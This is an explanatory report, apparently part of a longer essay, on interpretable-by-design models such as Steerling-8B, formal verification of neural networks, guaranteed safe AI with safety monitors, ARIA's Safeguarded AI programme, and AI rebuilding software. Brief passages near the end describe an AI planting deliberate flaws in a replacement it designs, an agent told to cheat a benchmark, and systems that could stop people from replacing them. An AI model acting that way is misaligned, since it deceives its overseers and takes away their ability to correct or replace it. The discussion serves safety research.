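On seven standard tests, Steerling-8B scored an average of 51.6%, about 10% below the average of six open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The last column excludes GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, because it has a large effect on the ranking.

| Model | Average of seven tests | Without GSM8K |
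|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |

Steerling-8B beats the two oldest models only because of GSM8K, for which Guide Labs had added mathematics to the last stage of training. But a model with much less training should score lower even without a concept layer. These results rule out a severe loss of performance from the concept layer, but they don't show whether there is a small loss or none.

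### Do the labels drive the output?

In a forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, a pseudonymous writer objected that training a network's internal numbers to match labels could make the network look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no effect on its decisions.

This objection is wrong about the last step. The labelled part of the sum enters every score, and changing it changes the score by an exact amount. But a weaker form of the objection still holds, because a number can carry information that its label doesn't mention, which researchers call concept leakage. In Guide Labs' example, the number for "sports" also contains information about gender. Removing that number would change the output by exactly the calculated amount, but someone who read the label would misunderstand why.

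During the main training run, Guide Labs often replaced the network's own estimates with the correct labels to try to prevent leakage. It phased this out in the last stage because no correct labels are available when people use the model.

In tests, Steerling-8B's concept layer accounts for 87.6% of the scores by size, but this figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts. There are three times as many unlabelled ones, so the labelled share could be much smaller. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that people can name some of the unlabelled concepts afterwards, including British spelling and typing errors. This is useful, but the design was meant to make such post-hoc explanation unnecessary.

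*Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports that removing the unexplained remainder, ε, from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when the company trained a smaller model without any remainder, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, was about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing scores 25%, so the smaller model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. The remainder seems to matter more while a network is learning than afterwards.

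The most direct evidence comes from steering, in which Guide Labs strengthened one concept inside the network and checked whether the text changed to match. An AI judge rated the results from 0 to 2 for 72 randomly chosen concepts.

| Method | Concept present | Quality of text | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
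| Steering, before extra training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Strengthening a concept clearly changes the text the model produces, so the labels reflect something that affects its output. But before the extra training, roughly a third of the concepts never became active however strongly Guide Labs pushed them, a failure it associates with rarer concepts. The extra training directly rewarded the model for producing words linked to the strengthened concept, so the improvement is weak evidence about what the concepts do when nobody is steering. Asking for the concept in plain words worked about as well overall as strengthening it.

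A more informative test would be to replace the trained model's own estimates with the correct labels. If its predictions became much worse, the estimates probably contained information that the labels leave out.

### Distance from the frontier

Kimi K3, the Chinese model from July 2026, has about 2.8 trillion weights, roughly 350 times as many as Steerling-8B. OpenAI's readable sparse models have at most tens of millions of non-zero weights, which makes them at least 80 times smaller than Steerling-8B.

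The difference in ability is just as large. Steerling-8B scores 46% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, 44% on GSM8K, and 8.5% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports 86%, 92% and 67% for GPT-4 on the same three tests. The leading models of late 2026 are far better still and can work on long programming projects without help. OpenAI tested its sparse models, by contrast, on choosing between two symbols.

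For Steerling-8B, much of this gap comes from its small budget. Guide Labs trained it on 320 graphics chips in about three weeks, and Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took nearly 300 times as much computing. Nobody has yet tried a concept layer with a frontier budget. In June 2026 the company opened an invitation-only preview of a product based on the model (Plant and Guo, 2026, *Introducing Clarity*). The sparse models' disadvantage, by contrast, would remain at any budget. OpenAI could afford to train a larger sparse model, but the same money would buy a far more capable dense one.

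### A choice within deep learning

Steerling-8B and OpenAI's sparse models are both transformers, so they are deep learning too, as are most current attempts at interpretable models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists five ways to build interpretability into a model, including sparse weights, sparse attention and replacements for the network's basic operations. All five are ways of building or training neural networks. If interpretable language models never reach full scale, the cause may be competition between kinds of deep learning rather than competition with a rival paradigm.

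This suggests that switching requires fairly few extra resources. Guide Labs used ordinary graphics chips and public collections of text, and the concept layer added only a few percent to the model's size. The company mainly lacked experience. It could copy established settings for the standard parts of the network but had to work out its own for the concept layer and the unusual diffusion process. A schedule that hid more of the text as training progressed looked slightly better in small experiments. In the full run, it coincided with a loss of about a quarter of the model's peak MMLU score, which Guide Labs had to repair with further training. Developers of conventional models can avoid many such mistakes because others have already made them.

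Incentives may be a bigger obstacle. Unlike linear attention, a concept layer does not make a model cheaper to run. It does not raise benchmark scores either, so a company has little reason to add one unless customers or regulators ask for it.

The capability that matters for the technological completion conjecture is a powerful AI system whose reasoning people can follow. A modified form of deep learning could provide it, but neither of these designs does yet. Steerling-8B's users can see which concepts contributed to a word, but not why the network activated them, and OpenAI's team can trace the reasoning only in very small models. Even if people could fully read a model, that would not prove that it will stay within set limits.

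## Can AI systems be built so that their behaviour is formally verified?

Engineers could use formal verification to prove that an AI system will stay within set limits, but only if somebody can state those limits mathematically. They can try to prove this about a neural network alone, about a larger system that checks what the network does, or about a program or plan that an AI has written. By late 2026, they could prove simple properties of networks far smaller than the leading language models, and AI was making software easier to verify. But nobody could prove that a powerful AI system would avoid causing harm in the open world.

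### Bounding a network's output

A test checks a network on one input at a time, whereas a verifier tries to prove that every input in a chosen region gives an acceptable output, or to find a counterexample. The property researchers study most is local robustness. If a network labels a photograph correctly, it should give the same label to every image that differs from the photograph by less than a set amount.

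The region contains far too many images to test, so the verifier calculates limits on the output. A network with two neurons is enough to show how. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, can each take any value from −1 to 1. One neuron calculates a = x₁ + x₂ and the other b = x₁ − x₂. Each neuron then replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU, and the network adds the two results:

z = max(0, a) + max(0, b)

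Suppose engineers need to prove that z never exceeds 2.5.

Interval bound propagation, the method that requires the least computation, keeps only the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Both a and b lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron's result lies between 0 and 2, and z cannot exceed 4. This limit is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method does not account for a reaching 2 only when x₂ is 1 and b reaching 2 only when x₂ is −1.

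A tighter method puts a straight line above each ReLU and keeps track of the original inputs. When a and b are between −2 and 2, max(0, a) is at most a/2 + 1 and max(0, b) is at most b/2 + 1. Therefore z ≤ (a + b)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This bound is closer but still not tight enough.

The verifier can then check each combination of signs for a and b separately. If both are positive, z = 2x₁. If only a is positive, z = x₁ + x₂, and if only b is, z = x₁ − x₂. If neither is, z = 0. None of these can exceed 2, which proves the property.

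Two neurons give four cases, but 300 could give 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of them because many neurons never change sign within the region, and straight-line limits settle many other cases early. Still, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast on all of them. They also find that memory often limits verifiers in practice, and they spread the work over several graphics chips with techniques that other engineers developed for training large models.

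### The largest networks so far

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 verifiers and 3,373 tasks in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the tasks by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. The runner-up's developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. These success rates are weak evidence of how verifiers perform on networks in general, because a set of tasks entered the main track only if at least half the participants voted for it.

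The table gives examples of what the verifiers had to prove.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The certificate's conditions hold in every state within set bounds |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Everything in a region around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The network gives suitable turn advice in specified situations |
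| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives a tiny change to every pixel |
| Image generators joined to a checking network | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The car in a generated picture appears at about the requested distance |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | The label survives changes to some or all pixels |

VGGNet-16 was also the largest network in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Size is only part of the difficulty. If few inputs vary, a verifier can often handle a big network by dividing the ranges of those inputs into small pieces. Transformers are harder to verify than simpler networks because they contain more kinds of curved operation. The competition's small vision transformers have two or three layers and label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

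The sentence classifiers come closest to a safety rule for chatbots. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. But a separate language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and the proof does not cover that step. A new paraphrase could also fall outside the region the verifier checked.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) went further by certifying the output of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, against small changes to the numbers that represent each token. At the size they calibrated, these changes are only 3–7% of what it takes to turn one token into another, so the guarantee covers no actual text except the original. For the whole model, they also estimated one source of error by sampling and doubled the result for safety, which is weaker than calculating a strict upper limit. GPT-2 small also has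 only 124 million parameters, and Kimi K3 is more than 20,000 times larger.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it becomes less accurate. One of the competition's classifiers labels 84% of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% would keep their correct label if every pixel changed by up to two brightness levels out of 255. For changes of up to eight levels, a similar network's figures are 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on the same photographs. As with OpenAI's sparse models, a developer competing on performance has little reason to accept the disadvantage.

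A proof can also fail to apply to the software that people run. Verifiers usually treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests verifiers on networks' actual code, but its largest networks have only 170,000 parameters. Verifiers have bugs too. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The organisers want every verifier to eventually produce a proof that another program can check.

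### Guaranteed safe AI

Even a perfect verifier for huge networks could not establish whether a chatbot's advice is harmful, because that depends on what happens after somebody follows it, and a rule about the network's inputs and outputs cannot capture those consequences.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore proposed to verify a whole system together with a description of its surroundings. Guaranteed safe AI, as they call it, has three parts:

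- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, including what its designers are unsure about.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose a neural network controls part of a power grid. The world model contains equations for the voltages and a range of possible demand, and the specification requires every voltage to stay within certain limits. When the network proposes an action, a monitor allows the action only if it is provably safe in the model. Otherwise a simple backup controller takes over. The network can remain opaque because the guarantee comes from the monitor and the backup.

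### Modelling the world and defining harm

Engineers already write models and specifications for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this becomes much harder for general-purpose AI. "Harm" has disputed borderline cases, and a model that could predict the harm from any piece of advice would need to contain a vast number of facts. A rule that the AI must never give advice it believes to be harmful would avoid this, but checking it would require a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs. For narrower jobs, a substitute specification may be good enough, such as a limit on the toxicity of the molecules a drug-discovery system proposes.

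People are the hardest thing to model. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online defence of the approach, a critic asks how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model whose range of possible reactions is certain to include the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar model, which allows each person a set of behaviours, and the verifier checks that the system is safe for all of them. But if the set includes everything a persuasive AI might talk somebody into, the verifier could approve almost nothing.

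Proponents of formal verification mainly respond to the claim that the world is too complex by arguing that a guarantee can account for the model's errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000, that minimum is 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. A system that runs for years would therefore need an extremely accurate model, and somebody would have to know how accurate it was in situations that had never occurred.

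Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is plausible, but the AI's own world model might be as opaque as the rest of the system. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to interpret.

They are more convincing when they point out that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. For example, someone who tests a chatbot assumes its future users will resemble the testers. However, a proof cannot begin until someone has written the assumptions down, and testing can reveal useful information long before then.

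### Verifying what an AI produces

If an AI writes a program, engineers can verify the program instead of the AI. They do not have to trust the AI, because a small proof checker can confirm every step of the proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark questions the habit of deploying powerful networks directly, and reports that AI succeeded in writing verified programs 27% to 82% of the time, depending on the programming language.

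Verified software has a good record. In a DARPA programme, it withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs grew so quickly with a program's size that few organisations could afford them. Cheaper proofs written by AI could change that.

A program can provably meet its specification and still do the wrong thing if the specification is wrong. Verifying a program written by an AI also doesn't limit what else the AI does. If the AI produces a plan, such as a delivery schedule or a clinical trial, any proof that the plan will work depends on a model of the outside world, and so faces the same difficulties as guaranteed safe AI.

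### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the largest attempt described here to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the budget as £59 million. Work began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

The original plan had three parts. Some teams would create mathematical languages and tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organisation would develop the machine learning to use them. ARIA's funding call set aside £18 million for this second part, or 31% of the total. Other teams would apply the resulting "gatekeeper" AI to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA hoped these examples would help persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

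ARIA funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18 million. It cancelled the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the teams.

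ARIA later dropped a second round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks, although projects from the first round continued. ARIA says on its page that it had assumed in its original plan that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this turned out to be false.

The new plan dates from May 2026. By then Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he had become an adviser. Her revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, confirms that ARIA moved the £18 million into tools instead of cutting it. She writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Its tools should let large groups of AI agents produce formally verified artefacts, such as code, chip designs and control systems that come with proofs. People would concentrate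 on checking the specifications and assumptions.

The first application is cybersecurity. ARIA is currently seeking teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks each finished system. Dalrymple suggested demonstrating the approach with a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

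### Absorbed, or made more feasible?

The dominant kind of AI may have absorbed the alternative. ARIA set out to change how companies deploy powerful AI, and now relies on those companies' models to do its work. A verified firewall can protect a power station from an AI system, but it does not limit what the AI system tries to do. ARIA will also give its tools away, and Dalrymple expects leading developers to train their next models with them, because a proof checker is harder to cheat than an ordinary test. If he is right, public money meant for an alternative will help improve the dominant kind of AI.

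The other reading is that progress in frontier AI made the alternative more feasible. The programme was never a rival to deep learning, since Ammann describes the £18 million as money for fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. Frontier companies then developed much of the necessary ability at their own expense, so ARIA could spend more on tools they were not building. ARIA can use an opaque model without relying on its honesty, because a proof checker's result does not depend on who wrote the proof.

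The second reading fits verified software better, and the first fits the original goal of controlling powerful AI. Making proofs easier to produce removes a real obstacle to secure software, but it does much less for a system that deals with the public, which still lacks an adequate world model and a definition of harm. Ammann also lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. ARIA had required its non-profit to have strong governance and security, but it has no such control over the companies whose models it now uses.

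ARIA gave up part of its own route because others were moving faster, much like the scientist in Acemoglu's model who expects a rival to overtake her, although ARIA did not need to make a profit. This was not lock-in in the strict sense, because switching costs did not trap ARIA. The decision was reasonable given what Dalrymple knew, but it means nobody will find out what a well-funded machine-learning team devoted to verifiable AI would have built.

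## Could advanced AI make abandoned or untried designs cheap to build?

ARIA gave up its machine-learning team because it expected frontier companies to develop the same abilities anyway. Similar reasoning might apply to neglected designs of every kind. Lock-in lasts partly because somebody has to pay skilled people to explore an untried design, rebuild an abandoned one, or convert everything that works with the incumbent design. If AI can do this work for a small fraction of the price, Bostrom's "tiny effort" may be enough.

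By late 2026, AI had made it cheap to rebuild and convert many kinds of software. It was much weaker at generating new designs, and it could not speed up a corrosion test. Cheaper research also helps the established design improve, so AI helps a neglected design most when that design only has to meet a fixed standard rather than outperform the established one.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

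Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* tests whether AI can rebuild a whole program without its source code. The AI gets documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It has no internet access. Its code must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including the roughly one third that Epoch AI hides so that a list of memorised answers cannot pass.

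One of the 25 programs is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, which has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. At $100 an hour and 40 hours a week, that would cost $8,000 to $68,000. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests.

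AI models rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once and came within 1% on four more, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The programs are all open source, so the models may have read some of the original code in training. But they rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they apparently had memorised.

MirrorCode resembles the revival of a lost technology, except that the original still works. A model that was unsure how gotree behaved could run it to find out. The engineers who had to make Fogbank again had no working factory to study.

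### Converting what depends on the incumbent

Adopters also have to convert whatever they built around the old design. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that an early tester used the model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in under a day, a job that would have taken a team of engineers weeks. *From Implementation to Verification* (2026) describes eight scientific projects in which researchers used coding agents to modernise old software. In one, agents translated a 20,000-line genome-alignment program into another programming language and reached 99.8% parity with the original. In another, they redesigned an artificial-genome generator to run on graphics chips, which cut each run from 1,610 seconds to 27.

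Easy conversion can also strengthen an incumbent, because the artificial-genome program now depends on the same type of chip that helped deep learning win. Moving software away from NVIDIA's chips is harder. *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* (Abraham and Okoli, 2026) notes that programs written for CUDA need substantial rewriting before they run on other companies' chips, and that portable alternatives often reach only 50–80% of full speed.

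Abraham and Okoli found ten basic features that graphics chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Apple all share. They wrote three small programs using only shared features and ran them on an NVIDIA chip and an Apple one. In five of six cases, these programs ran at 98% or more of the speed of similar programs using each maker's special features. But on the NVIDIA chip, both versions of the matrix multiplication program ran at only about a tenth of the speed of NVIDIA's own library. NVIDIA's advantage therefore seems to lie largely in years of tuning. Abraham and Okoli did not test whether AI could do that tuning, but AI should be well suited to it, because anyone can test whether new code is correct and how fast it runs.

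### Writing the proofs

Formally verified designs have been rare partly because experts had to write the proofs, and AI can now write proofs at a very high level. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This theorem means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's width. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the late 1970s.

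Proofs about software are usually less deep than this but very long, and AI can also handle long proofs. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to shorten a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written for Lean, a program that checks every step.

### Looking for designs that nobody has tried

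Exploring a new kind of AI takes experiments, which use expensive computing time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models and human experts use that time. Each participant worked on a research problem, such as choosing training data for a language model, with one graphics chip for up to 40 hours. The participant decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same AI programmer wrote everyone's code. The study included eight problems and 24 experts, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard.

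The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as those attempts, with a wide margin of error (1.15 to 4.37 times). At 2.3 times, it would need about nine hours of computing to match a result that took the expert 20 hours. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Faster trials make researchers less likely to give up on a good design after bad luck. In the earlier example based on Cowan's model, the planner wrongly abandons a good design about one time in nine. If trials take a tenth as long, the delay from each one causes a loss of about 1% instead of 10%, and the best policy is to continue until failures outnumber successes by two. The planner then abandons a good design about one time in 81.

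Somebody still has to think of the design. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the AI submissions by originality. Each one adjusted a known recipe, combined published methods or altered a published component. None of them, and none of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs, contained a component new to the literature. The human experts invented nothing new either, so a 40-hour problem with a clear score may be a poor test of inventiveness.

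*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals, based on papers published up to 2025, with the papers that people published in 2026. None of the six models that wrote the proposals was among the strongest available. The proposals matched the human papers' problems far more often than their methods. Differing from the human papers is not necessarily a fault, since a search for untried designs should find ideas that other researchers missed. But eleven reviewers, who did not know which documents came from AI, gave the proposals that resembled no human paper the lowest score for expected success, 47 out of 100. Proposals that resembled a human paper scored 54, and the human papers scored 71.

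The models' proposals were also repetitive. K2 Horizon's proposals on machine-learning systems scored 49% for variety when it chose its own subjects, compared with 85% for human papers. Its score rose to almost 85% when Zhong and colleagues assigned topics and let the agents read one another's proposals. AI systems that do research might therefore neglect unusual designs even more than people do, unless someone tells them what to explore.

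Open-ended research is harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave frontier agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. For now, this gap makes AI more useful for reviving an abandoned design, whose purpose and principles people already know, than for finding an untried one.

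### Turning opaque models into readable ones

Opaque models can help people build readable ones. Someone building an explainable boosting machine has to choose which combinations of inputs to include. With nine inputs there are 36 pairs and 84 sets of three, too many for a person to study. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) used TabPFN to choose among them. They gave TabPFN a dataset, hid different groups of inputs and recorded how its predictions changed. The combinations that most often mattered became terms in the readable model, which then learned from the original data.

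Jia and colleagues tried this on 79 datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten inputs. The readable models usually predicted better than versions that used standard methods to choose their combinations. In a comparison of six models on one collection of datasets, the readable model had an average rank of 2.3 for accuracy, ahead of XGBoost at 3.3 but behind TabPFN at 1.6, though these ranks don't measure how much less accurate it was than TabPFN.

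OpenAI's bridges between sparse and dense networks leave the opaque network in use. Here, people can discard the opaque network, TabPFN, because it only suggested which terms to include. They can inspect every term in the finished model without trusting TabPFN.

An AI might also turn a neural network into an ordinary program by repeatedly running the network and imitating its behaviour, the way the models in MirrorCode reproduced gotree. But people wrote gotree in 16,000 lines of code, so a compact program with its behaviour was known to exist. Nobody knows whether any program short enough for people to read could do what a large language model does.

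### Catching up or reaching a fixed standard

AI will also speed up work on the dominant design. Suppose that the dominant design gets 99% of research effort, an alternative gets 1%, and each improves in proportion to the effort spent on it. Suppose also that AI then makes all research ten times as productive.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's gain each year | 99 points | 990 points |
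| Alternative's gain each year | 1 point | 10 points |
| Growth of the gap each year | 98 points | 980 points |
| Time for the alternative to gain 30 points | 30 years | 3 years |

The alternative never catches up, and it falls behind ten times as fast. But someone who needs only those 30 points gets them in three years instead of thirty. The alternative could catch up if the incumbent's progress levels off or the alternative's share of effort grows, but faster research alone does not cause either.

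The kind of target depends on the job. A controller for a power grid has to keep voltages within limits that do not change when chatbots improve. A model that screens patients for heart disease also has a roughly fixed target. A general-purpose assistant has to compete with the best one on sale, so a readable assistant as good as today's leading models might find few buyers in three years. Reactors have to meet both kinds of target, because safety limits change slowly while the price of electricity from gas and solar panels keeps changing.

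If a program provably never reveals a password under certain assumptions, a cleverer attacker does not make the proof any weaker. The attacker can only look for something the assumptions left out. This is unusual in computer security, which otherwise looks like a race to keep up because attackers will use the newest AI.

### What stays expensive

A tenfold speedup from AI would cut a 30-year project to three years only if it applied to all the work. If ten of those years are spent waiting for metal to corrode or for fuel to age in a test reactor, and AI speeds up only the other 20, the project takes 12 years.

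Computing power is the equivalent constraint on new kinds of AI. Each TasteVal experiment ran on a single chip, but a full-scale trial of a new design needs thousands of chips for weeks, whoever plans it. As ideas become easier to produce, more of them will compete for the same chips, and the companies that own the chips will probably favour projects that pay off soon.

A hobbyist could pay for a $251 rebuilding project, so it hardly needs a business case, but a frontier-sized readable model does, and cheaper research does not create customers for it.

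Missing know-how is another obstacle to reviving old physical technologies. AI can search millions of documents, but if nobody recorded a vital step, people have to rediscover it by experiment.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. A utility that received a perfect reactor design would still need a licence, a fuel supplier and a trained crew. Kapoor and colleagues treat such bottlenecks as problems to work on. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials take years, so they ask how to speed up drug testing too.

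### Trusting a replacement that an AI designed

If an opaque AI designs its own replacement, the result may contain mistakes or deliberate flaws. A small proof checker such as Lean can rule out some of them, even if nobody understands the proof.

Mathematicians are already in this position. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that apparently no human had understood more than a few of the proofs, if any. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, described one of the proof's constructions as "some alien craziness".

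Mathematicians can still rely on the theorem because people wrote the conjecture and studied its meaning for decades before the proof existed. A specification for a safe AI system would be much longer and newer. If people let the AI write the specification as well, the checker might confirm that a system has a property nobody wanted.

Without a proof, people have to rely on tests. If a rebuilt program misbehaves on one input in 10,000, there is an 82% chance that 2,000 random tests will all miss the fault, and a deliberately hidden fault could affect far fewer inputs. Epoch AI prevents some kinds of cheating by scoring each MirrorCode program in a separate environment that does not contain the original, and when it told an agent to cheat, the agent failed. But this setup does not reveal rare faults.

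### Would the replacement arrive in time?

AI may not be able to build a safer kind of AI cheaply until it is already powerful enough that people urgently need one. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the experimental efficiency of frontier models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. When they put this trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the result a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. A three-year project that began in December 2026 would finish in December 2029, in time for the first date but a year too late for the second.

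Safety research may also speed up less than other AI research, because it is harder to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Even experienced people do not always agree on which safety research is worth doing. Researchers at Anthropic recorded which proposal experienced safety researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs, and estimated that other human researchers would agree with 77% of those choices, compared with 50% for guessing.

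If AI made work on the dominant design ten times as fast and work on a safer one only three times as fast, thirty years of work on the safer design would take ten years. In those ten years, the dominant design would make as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old pace.

Developers could gain time by slowing work on the dominant design, and Anthropic itself has called for "pacing the frontier". They could also start with the safer systems that AI can already help to build, such as verified software and readable models for narrow jobs. A late replacement would still be worth having if people could switch to it, but it would be of little use if the earlier systems had already done irreversible harm or could stop people from replacing them.
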